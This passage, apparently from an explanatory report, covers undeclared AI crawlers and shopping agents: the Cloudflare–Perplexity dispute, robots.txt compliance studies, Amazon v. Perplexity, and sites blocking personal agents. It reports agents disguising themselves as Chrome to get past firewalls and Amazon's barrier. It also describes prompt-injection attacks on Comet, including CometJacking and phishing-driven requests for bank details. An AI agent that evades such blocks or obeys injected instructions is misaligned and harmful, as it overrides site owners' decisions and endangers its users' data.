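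Cloudflare's experiment is consistent with this argument. Every relevant fetch followed a question that a researcher had typed, and there was no sign that Perplexity was collecting unlisted sites in bulk. However, while the argument gives a reason to ignore robots.txt, it does not explain a change of name. Perplexity already had a name for user-requested fetches, Perplexity-User. The site owners had specifically blocked it with firewall rules, but something that looked like Chrome fetched the pages anyway.

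Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare did not understand how modern assistants work. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) objected that ChatGPT, also a modern assistant, had obeyed the test sites' instructions to stop.

Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports that Perplexity attributed up to 6 million of the daily requests to BrowserBase, which runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents to use. Since 6 million is the top of Cloudflare's range, Perplexity was in effect disputing the whole estimate. Perplexity did not deny all connection with such services, and TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* describes a mix-up over a third-party service that it used.

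This objection is weak against the evidence from the test domains, though much stronger against the traffic estimate. Hardly anyone but Cloudflare and Perplexity had a reason to know the test domains existed. A stray scanner might have found one, but that would not explain how the site's contents got into Perplexity's answers. If a BrowserBase machine fetched those pages, it was most likely working for Perplexity.

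Cloudflare attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to Perplexity by the fingerprint alone. Fingerprints can identify software quite precisely. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents to protected test sites and could tell all of them from people, and from one another, by their connections, request headers and browser properties. But many companies can rent the same software. If Perplexity used BrowserBase for some of its fetches, a fingerprint taken from those would also match BrowserBase's other customers. Cloudflare published neither the fingerprint nor an error rate, so nobody outside Cloudflare can check how much of the traffic was Perplexity's.

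Perplexity also argued that a company which "can't tell a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper" should not decide which traffic is legitimate. Montti, writing for Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity made a strong case. A fingerprint identifies a tool but not the purpose of a visit, so blocking by fingerprint will stop some harmless assistants. But a site can recognise a helpful assistant much more easily if the assistant gives its name, which the disputed visitor did not do.

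Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells bot detection, and its post advised readers on which of its products would stop Perplexity. A month earlier it had announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, as Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* recounts. It was also setting up a system to charge AI companies for each crawl, which a company could avoid paying by getting past the block. Cloudflare also decides who is on its verified list. These interests don't make its logs false, and Perplexity had at least as much at stake, but the case against Perplexity rests almost entirely on Cloudflare's account.

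### Whether a fetch for a user is crawling

Support for Perplexity's distinction has grown since 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, four months after Cloudflare praised it for following the file. Perplexity's documentation takes the same position on Perplexity-User. Anthropic disagrees and says all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for users.

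*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robots.txt standard gives rules for crawlers, which it calls automated clients, but doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. The standard therefore doesn't settle whether its rules apply to those fetches.

The argument for an exemption is that browsers do not check robots.txt either. A blind user whose assistant reads a page aloud seems to be doing much the same thing as a sighted user reading it in a browser.

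Chen and colleagues only partly accept the comparison. An assistant fetches a page on demand, as a browser does, but then passes it to software that rewrites it and may keep a copy. In their tests, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. After a page changed, Anthropic's and xAI's services kept serving the old version for a day or more. A copy used to answer many people's questions for a day is more like a search index than an open browser tab. If Perplexity uses a page only for the person who asked, it has a better claim to an exemption than those three companies.

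Cloudflare's researchers asked about particular sites, but people often ask a general question and let the assistant choose which sites to visit. A single question to ChatGPT or Claude can trigger 10 to 40 fetches, according to earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues. To a site owner, this load may resemble crawling, even if a user's question prompted it. AI traffic also grew quickly during 2025. TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring to publishers, counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of the year and one for every 31 at the end, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

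Cloudflare has moved towards Perplexity's view that fetching a page at a user's request is not crawling, but it still lets sites refuse such fetches. In July 2026 it divided AI bots into those that index pages for search, those that collect training data, and agents, which act in real time for a person. It counts ChatGPT-User as an agent. For sites that joined on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertising.

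That seems the better way to divide the question. A site owner may reasonably treat a fetch made for a user more or less strictly than a training crawl, but can only do so if the visitor identifies itself. Anyone who thinks user-requested fetches deserve better treatment than crawling therefore has a particular reason to want them labelled.

### How often AI visitors ignore robots.txt

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), the source of the most quoted figures on compliance, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, four times the share it had found earlier. PPC Land reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. These two numbers do not show a trend, because one is a share of requests and the other a share of fetchers.

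ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never agreed to follow robots.txt. Bots that few sites have named will also look more compliant than they are, since they have fewer rules to break. Only 13% of European sites disallow Perplexity-User, compared with 26% in North America.

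Counts of identified bots also leave out any visitor disguised as Chrome, and they may attribute an impostor's visit to the company whose name it borrowed. Impostors seem to be fairly rare among search crawlers, as the 2025 estimate for Googlebot and Baiduspider suggested. Seiden and colleagues, who traced chatbot answers through planted facts, found that every Googlebot visit behind an answer came from Google's own network. But six of the 18 chatbots they traced had used visitors with ordinary browser names. This evidence suggests that a site owner who relies on names will miss more AI traffic through concealment than through impersonation, although none of these figures measures how often impostors use the names of AI companies' bots.

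Experiments on researchers' own sites avoid some of these problems. In one, Liu et al. (2025) tested which AI crawlers respected robots.txt. According to Fayolle and colleagues' summary, the large AI companies' crawlers generally did, while several AI applications did so inconsistently. Another study, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that scrapers complied less as the file became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked it.

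Chen and colleagues' own method deals directly with the problem of attribution that Cloudflare and Perplexity argued about. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services about pages on two websites they ran, and put a different tag in the web address they gave to each service. Any request with OpenAI's tag therefore came from a question to OpenAI's service, whatever name or network it used. These were the results through the companies' programming interfaces:

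| Service | Name it gave | Did it request robots.txt? | Total requests per question when the site replied "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Never | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, within an hour before 99.9% of page requests | 1 |
| xAI | An ordinary Mac browser | None that the researchers could attribute to it | 4 to 14 |

The robots.txt file on these sites allowed everyone, so the third column shows who read the file, not who would have obeyed it. The last column comes closer to Cloudflare's experiment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each made one request and did not try again after it was refused, and no other visitor then requested the page under a different name. xAI's fetcher sent several overlapping requests whether or not a page failed, so its higher number doesn't show that it reacted to the refusal. A site could not have identified its requests by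 name or address. They came from more than a thousand networks, and in a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies.

A smaller test gave a different impression of ChatGPT. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes giving 12 assistants two secret pages each, one of which robots.txt disallowed. Nine fetched the disallowed page, but ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT's result is hard to reconcile with TollBit's count, or with a fetcher that never requests robots.txt. The test used the chat app, which may work differently from the programming interface that Chen and colleagues used. It was also a single attempt, and an assistant may fail to fetch a page for reasons unrelated to robots.txt.

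The same test shows why BrowserBase's role was hard to judge from outside. The scraping company Diffbot fetched the pages under an ordinary browser name, and Microsoft's Copilot then reported what was on them without visiting them itself. Nothing in the site's log connected the visit with Microsoft, so the connection could be detected only through the secret address.

### Perplexity since August 2025

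Cloudflare predicted that Perplexity's behaviour would change as soon as the accusation was public, and later tests have not found a disguised Perplexity visitor. In Search Engine World's test, Perplexity identified itself as Perplexity-User and visited from an address on its published list. It obeyed a disallow line, although its documentation says such lines may not apply. However, its chatbot said it could not open a page that, according to the server log, it had just fetched.

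When Seiden and colleagues questioned Perplexity in March and April 2026, its answers contained facts they had shown only to PerplexityBot or only to Googlebot, but none they had shown only to a visitor that identified itself as a browser. Perplexity had not publicly documented any use of Google's copies of web pages. Reddit had sued Perplexity in October 2025 over the alleged scraping of Reddit posts from Google's search results.

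Site owners can't easily withdraw text that reaches Perplexity this way. The researchers took ten of their sites offline, and two weeks later Perplexity was still repeating what had been on them. They gave ten other sites a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots, and Perplexity still repeated those sites' contents after one week but not after two. The new file may have caused the change, although ten sites and one round of questions are too few to rule out chance. To keep Google's copy out of Perplexity's answers from the start, an owner might have to leave Google's search results altogether, which is impractical for most.

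Cloudflare saw Perplexity disguise its crawler after a firewall had blocked both of its declared names. The later tests by Search Engine World and by Seiden and colleagues used only robots.txt, so they do not show whether Perplexity has stopped disguising its crawler or would still do so if a firewall blocked it.

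## Amazon v. Perplexity and the law on agents that do not identify themselves

In August 2025, the month Cloudflare published its post about Perplexity's crawler, Perplexity was also in a dispute with Amazon over a disguised AI agent. The agent is built into Comet, Perplexity's web browser, and can shop for its user. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, Perplexity refused, and Amazon sued under anti-hacking law. A year later, the case produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on how that law applies to AI agents.

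### From the first warning to the lawsuit

The two companies had clashed before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature ordered goods for subscribers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might struggle to return things bought through someone else's account. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had settled terms.

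Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. The agent, called the Assistant, worked inside the customer's own Amazon account, and the browser sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* takes the next events from Amazon's complaint, so they are one side's version:

- On 4 August, Amazon told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that agents had to be open about what they were and that Comet's agent was not allowed in the store. Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity advertised it that way.
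- On 19 August, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts.
- On 20 August, Perplexity released an update that got past the barrier.
- On 12 and 29 September, Amazon complained to Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, who did not deny that Comet was entering the store without identifying itself.
- On 2 October, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone.

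In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave Perplexity until 3 November to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon sued on 4 November in federal court in northern California, claiming damages well above $260,000. In the complaint, which MLex quotes in *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of trespassing through code.

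Amazon also argued that Comet broke with industry practice, because other browsers with AI agents use a separate string for the agent's requests. The practice was probably less settled than Amazon claimed. Wang and colleagues found that many agents running in a user's browser send Chromium's generic string, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out identifying strings every day. But Amazon had told Perplexity directly that it did not want the agent, whereas Vivaldi took Chrome's name mostly to get past old code that was not written to target Vivaldi.

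Renaming the whole browser would not have given Amazon what it asked for either, because people also use Comet by hand. The user-agent string would have had to change each time the Assistant took over.

### How the Assistant works

Comet runs on the user's computer. Suppose its user is logged in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to buy toilet paper:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would.
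2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with the user's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. AI software on those servers works out the next step, such as which button to press, and sends an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then sends Amazon its next request.

The steps repeat until the order is complete. Amazon's server exchanges data only with the browser, so it receives the customer's own IP address and cookies. Perplexity says that it stores passwords only on the user's device. The trial judge found that private account information reached Perplexity's servers. Both can be true, because a screenshot of an account page can show a customer's orders without showing the password.

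### Security, advertising and competition

Amazon also argued that Comet was a security risk because attackers could turn it against its own user. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. Kaba cited reports of an attack called CometJacking, in which a single click made the Assistant steal its user's data, and of Comet following a link in an obvious phishing email and then asking the user for bank details. The technology blog Educated Guesswork explains that such weaknesses matter so much in a shopping agent because the browser has to act as you to buy something for you.

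A truthful user-agent string would let a shop respond to these weaknesses, though it would not fix any of them. The shop could, for example, ask the customer to confirm any purchase an agent makes. Kaba's complaint that Perplexity's disguise prevented Amazon from managing the risk at all is fair, even if Amazon had other motives.

Advertising was probably one of Amazon's reasons for objecting to Comet. Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 22% from a year earlier. Advertisers pay for ads that people see, so Amazon has to filter out views by agents before billing them, and it listed this work among the costs that Comet imposed. The filtering would be easy if agents identified themselves. But Amazon would still lose money whenever an agent bought something and the customer never saw an ad, and it could prevent that only by keeping the agent out.

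Perplexity said advertising was the real reason for the lawsuit. In a post called "Bullying is Not Innovation", quoted in Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it wrote that "Amazon should love this" because easier shopping means more sales, but that Amazon preferred to show people ads and confusing offers. Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon denied that advertising was the motive and said that Comet made shopping worse. Kaba gave the example that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way.

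Perplexity also argued from the user's rights, comparing the Assistant to an employee hired by the user, with "exactly the same permissions you have", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* reports. Amazon answered that such services should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part. The comparison helps Perplexity less than it seems to, because a customer may send an assistant to a shop, but the shop may turn the assistant away.

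Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity because they worried about the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions that also work through volunteers' accounts. If a platform's objection were enough to make Comet illegal, these tools might be illegal too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which focused on which computer communicates with which. The appeals court later relied on the brief's description of this communication.

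### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. The CFAA is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The second claim was under California's similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

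On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party until the court decides the case. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The cost of the hours Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet easily passed the $5,000 threshold.

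Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and its users gave it their Facebook logins. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, but it continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the decision means that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have shared their logins voluntarily, and that access after such a letter is unauthorized. On this reading, Perplexity's access to Amazon was unauthorized after Amazon's letter of 31 October.

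The injunction would have barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had collected. Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the order turned out to be wrong, but Chesney refused. The order never took effect because Chesney delayed it by seven days and two appeals judges then suspended it, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March.

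### Who accesses Amazon's computers

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Chesney had concentrated on whether Perplexity had permission, but the three appeals judges first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. They followed *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of one.

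According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges first found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were not merely passive, since they directed the Assistant inside protected pages. The judges replied that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not the same as gaining entry.

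They then considered whether the Assistant had accessed Amazon's computers on Perplexity's behalf. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies. The Assistant, they wrote, is "a tool, not a person", however advanced. A tool needs someone to use it, and they decided that the customer was the user. Perplexity therefore had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it no longer mattered whether it had Amazon's permission.

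The part of this reasoning most open to argument is its treatment of the customer as the one using the tool, since Perplexity could be described that way too. The customer says what to buy, but Perplexity's servers determine how the Assistant carries out the request. The court itself wrote that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

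Another reason the judges resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour was that the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguities in such laws in favour of the defendant, a principle called the rule of lenity. Under Amazon's interpretation, customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity to enter. The judges did not think Congress meant a law against hacking to reach that far.

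Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. California defines access more broadly, and its law also covers a person who causes unauthorized access. Perplexity's instructions lead to each click, but the judges again treated the customer as the person responsible.

They also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) compares *Power Ventures* with *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a case about a browser extension. Comet falls somewhere between the two.

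| Case | What the company's software did | Outcome under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site | Liable. The court mostly discussed permission and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers |
| *BrandTotal* | Passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer | Not liable for this collection, because the extension did not communicate with Meta's servers |
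| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Clicked and navigated in the user's browser on instructions from Perplexity's servers | Amazon unlikely to succeed, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's |

### Limits of the ruling

The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Its decision covers what counts as access under the hacking laws for an agent built like Comet's, based on the evidence at an early stage of the case. A court could rule differently on an agent that runs on its operator's servers and connects to the shop from there. Google-Agent works this way, and so did the undeclared crawler that Cloudflare described. The crawler's operator might have another defence, because the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization".

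Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise companies that offer agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other people's websites. This advice favours agents that run on the customer's own computer, the kind that websites have the most trouble recognising.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, doubts that the line between tool and operator will be easy to find. In comments published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As he understands the case, the brokers operated the software, and RMG helped them avoid blocks by routing their requests through many IP addresses. If a supplier that helps this much can lose, courts will have to examine what each agent's operator does, at considerable cost to everyone involved.

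On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision had weakened site owners' ability "to set the terms" on which AI agents enter secure systems (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, which left the August decision in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That was still the latest reported ruling in early December 2026. The lawsuit continues before the trial court, where Amazon may try to prove that Comet works differently from how the appeals court described it.

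The decision does not require Amazon to allow agents. Amazon may still detect and block them by technical means, and it later blocked Meta's agent.

### What concealment can still cost

The decision lowers P, the penalty for a detected disguise in the inequality given earlier. In the example there, a disguise was worthwhile only if the site blocked more than 65% of honest visitors. With no penalty, that threshold would drop to 25%. An agent like Comet's now faces a much weaker threat of a hacking claim in the Ninth Circuit, but other claims remain possible.

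The most obvious claim is breach of contract. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example with a user-agent string, and allow them only on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules could compare prices but could not log in and place an order. A shopping agent that identifies itself to Amazon therefore loses the function its users want most, so the terms give it little reason to do so.

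Amazon has a similar rule for businesses that sell through its site. Since 4 March 2026, its agreement with them has included an Agent Policy that requires automated software to identify itself and follow Amazon's access rules.

The appeals court said in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". However, the customer accepted those terms when opening an account, while Perplexity chose the user-agent string. If Amazon sued for breach of contract, the natural defendant would be a customer who may not know what string the browser sends. A penalty on customers deters the operator only indirectly, by making them wary of its product.

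Amazon could try other legal claims against Perplexity. It might argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts (tortious interference) or interfered with Amazon's servers as property (trespass to chattels). Wilson Sonsini also mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around certain technical protections for copyrighted works. The August 2025 update might matter here, since Perplexity released it a day after Amazon's barrier went up. The Ninth Circuit did not decide any of these questions.

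*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that claims for breaking a user agreement can be expensive. The data company hiQ won its appeal on the CFAA, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The two companies then agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But hiQ was itself a party to the agreement it broke, which may not be true of a company whose customers use its browser.

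Goldman sees a policy problem in relying on contracts. If every site can set binding conditions on the software its visitors use, ordinary people may break those conditions without knowing, or have to check each site's terms before opening it. But Amazon had clearly stated that it did not want Comet's agent, and it is hard to say why the law should ignore such a refusal. Goldman expects trade-offs and no easy answer.

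Neither of the hacking laws in the case generally requires software to give its real name. A false user-agent string is at most evidence for another claim, such as that an operator knew it was unwelcome. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray report growing interest in federal and state legislation on agents. On 2 December 2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still described essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially for the developers of the AI models inside them.

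### Telling a person and telling a server

Some laws require AI systems to disclose what they are, but only to people. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote.

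These laws protect people who might trust a message more, or react to it differently, because they think a human wrote it. Comet's user already knows that the Assistant is an AI. Amazon's server is not a person, and a request for a product page contains no message that would be more persuasive coming from a human. Comet could therefore meet its Article 50 duty to its user while identifying itself to Amazon as Chrome.

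The two kinds of disclosure also take different forms. For a person, an understandable notice that they are talking to an AI is enough, such as a line at the top of a chat. A server needs a machine-readable label in every request, and the label must identify the specific agent if the server is to apply a per-agent rule. Someone who learns that they are talking to an AI can continue the conversation, but a server may refuse a labelled request before the agent has received the page.

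An agent could face both questions in a single errand. While it chooses a kettle, only the shop's terms require it to identify itself. If the kettle arrives broken, the agent might ask for a refund in the shop's chat window. When a human employee answers, Article 50 may require the agent's provider to make sure that the employee knows an AI is writing.

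## Websites that block personal agents, and attackers that pose as them

The appeals court left Amazon free to block AI agents by technical means, and in September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. A personal agent does tasks for one person, often inside that person's accounts. OpenAI, Google and others also offer personal agents, for tasks including booking a restaurant or buying shoes, according to a Verge report excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). DataDome, which sells bot protection, measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 and found Muse reaching sensitive forms, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*.

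### Who refused which agents

Two accounts cover most of the refusals that followed. Neely's *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026) summarises The Verge's report of 17 October. *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relays reporting by Engadget and TechCrunch.

| Company | What happens to agents | Reason or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It blocks Muse | Its Conditions of Use |
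| JPMorgan Chase | It blocks agents from customer accounts | Security |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks agents from customer accounts | Security |
| Yelp | It admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme | Payment |
| eBay | Its rules forbid unauthorised agents that buy for users | Control over automated access |
| Delta | Agents cannot book tickets | It has no integration for outside agents, and has not confirmed a deliberate block |
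| Walmart | Muse runs into anti-bot checks | Reportedly unintended |

Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no name to list in robots.txt and the August ruling had left Amazon unable to use the anti-hacking law, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026). OpenAI's bots had been easier to refuse because OpenAI had published their names. In November 2025, Amazon added two short rules to its robots.txt file telling ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot to stay out (Modern Retail, 2025). Muse's lack of a name made Amazon's refusal of it harder to write and to enforce. Terms of use cannot stop a request by themselves, so Amazon needs either Meta's cooperation or another way to recognise Muse.

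JPMorgan gave the most specific reason. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents move money by using shared login details and reading the screen, which he called unsafe. The bank tries to block these methods. Barnum also warned that customers who give an agent their login details might be liable for what it does. An agent using a customer's password can look to the bank like a thief using the same password. InternetUA adds that a mistaken transfer can be much more serious than a mistaken grocery order, which is merely inconvenient.

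Yelp's condition is closer to a price than a ban. Neely, a business adviser, suspects that many companies block agents for commercial reasons, because an agent between a business and its customers can keep their data and take a share of the profit. A commercial motive would also explain why Amazon blocks Muse but offers its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites.

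### Accidental blocks

Walmart is a partner of Meta, yet its site has asked Muse to pass checks meant to confirm that a visitor is human. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, lists this kind of mistake, where a site's defences take an agent for a scraper, among the causes of blocking. Users have also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak, but a user who sees an error page usually can't tell whether the block is intentional. Delta's case is also unclear, because a booking page built only for people might stop an agent even if the site has no rule against agents.

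Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, traces these mistakes to a rule of thumb that sites have followed for about twenty years, which is to let humans through and stop or slow bots. The rule worked tolerably well while few customers used automation, but it now hinders customers who send an agent to buy something. Worley is an executive at SEON, which sells fraud prevention, but Walmart's trouble with its partner's agent supports the point.

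An operator could have a reason to disguise its agent even on a website that wants the agent's business, because the site may block it by accident. If Walmart's defences stop Meta's agent, Muse, for looking automated, stating its name honestly won't help unless those defences take names into account. Making it look more human, however, might help.

### The customer behind the agent

According to Neely's paraphrase, Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else* (Ginzburg, 2026) adds that when a site refuses agents, they stop sending customers there without complaining. Ginzburg runs an AI company, Encore AI, so has an interest in persuading businesses to accommodate agents.

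How much a business loses this way depends on what the customer does next. Someone who asked an agent for a kettle may well accept one from another shop, particularly if the agent never mentions the shop that refused it. A JPMorgan customer whose agent fails to pay a bill can't simply switch to another bank's account, and will probably log in by hand. Amazon falls in between, because many of its customers would open the site themselves and see the advertisements that an agent skips. The argument is strongest for smaller shops selling things that are available elsewhere, and fairly weak for banks.

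### A disguised agent at a telecom carrier

In November 2026 Cequence, which sells bot management, published one observation of AI agents posing as humans and one of bots posing as AI agents. Pogorelec (2026) describes both in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans, and defenses believe both*.

In September, a large telecom carrier's sites began receiving a new kind of automated traffic, one day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent. The traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The software behind it presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser while it signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (an extra step such as entering a code sent to a phone), looked at bills, checked whether devices qualified for trade-in and put new ones in the cart.

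When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, as expected of people who restart their computers at different times. In the suspicious traffic, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to about 98% in some 48 hours. Thousands of separate customers would be unlikely to update together that quickly, but a single operator running a fleet of browsers in the cloud could easily replace them all at once.

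This clue only works on a group. Cequence must have separated the suspicious visitors from the carrier's other visitors in some other way before it could see how quickly they updated their browsers. The update then confirmed that one operator was behind them. The carrier couldn't have used it to tell whether a particular customer's session came from an agent, and an operator could remove the clue by updating its browsers gradually.

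The case shows that a real, apparently useful agent can work inside customers' accounts without identifying itself. The operator may not have meant to deceive anyone, since a cloud browser may send a normal browser string by default. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the visits continued under monitoring. The write-up doesn't name the carrier or the agent, so outsiders can't check whether the visits were linked to the September launch. That link seems to be based mainly on timing.

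Other figures suggest that unidentified agents are common. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, another seller of bot defences, found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions from July to September. This category is broader than disguise, because it could include an agent that gave its true name without proof. Over 65% of Arkose's customers saw agents on logins, registrations, checkouts or similar transactions.

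### A password attack under an agent's name

An attacker targeting an online marketplace posed as a widely used consumer AI agent. In one week in October, 414,210 visits arrived under the agent's name, or about 41 a minute. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The attacker was credential stuffing, which means trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk in case people reused their passwords across sites.

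There were about one and a half times as many false visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week, so counting both would have made agent traffic look two and a half times as large as it was. The share of false visits was far higher than the 0.4% of requests that were suspect in the earlier estimate for Googlebot, but one attack on one marketplace is weak evidence of how common impersonation is overall.

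Cequence says the attacker used the name as cover, which is plausible. When hardly any legitimate software signed in to shops, an automated visitor on the sign-in page was suspicious under any name. Now that personal agents sign in for their users, a site's owner may hesitate to block one that customers rely on. But every visit failed, so the case doesn't show that the name got the attacker past any defence.

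Unlike the carrier's visitor, the attacker made a claim that the site could have tested. If the real agent came from published addresses or signed its requests, the site could have detected the impostor on its first visit. Blocking the name without checking it would have stopped the real agent's users too, and the attacker could have picked another name. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials. Sites can thus block an honest operator's agent because of what someone else did under its name, which gives the operator one more reason to have the agent identify itself as Chrome.

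Both observations favour behavioural detection, which Cequence sells, because in each case the behaviour was revealing even though the name was useless. The details are specific enough to be believable, but Cequence chose which cases to publish.

### Other costs of being recognised

A site that recognises an agent can block it, send it a different page, as sites once did to Opera, or show it a different price. A shop might offer a discount to an agent known for comparing many sellers, and charge more to one whose users usually accept its first suggestion. Neely (2026) warns in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a company that can see agents' sessions at many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, and that these could support price discrimination and targeted advertising. An attacker who recognises an agent can prepare a page to exploit that agent's weaknesses.

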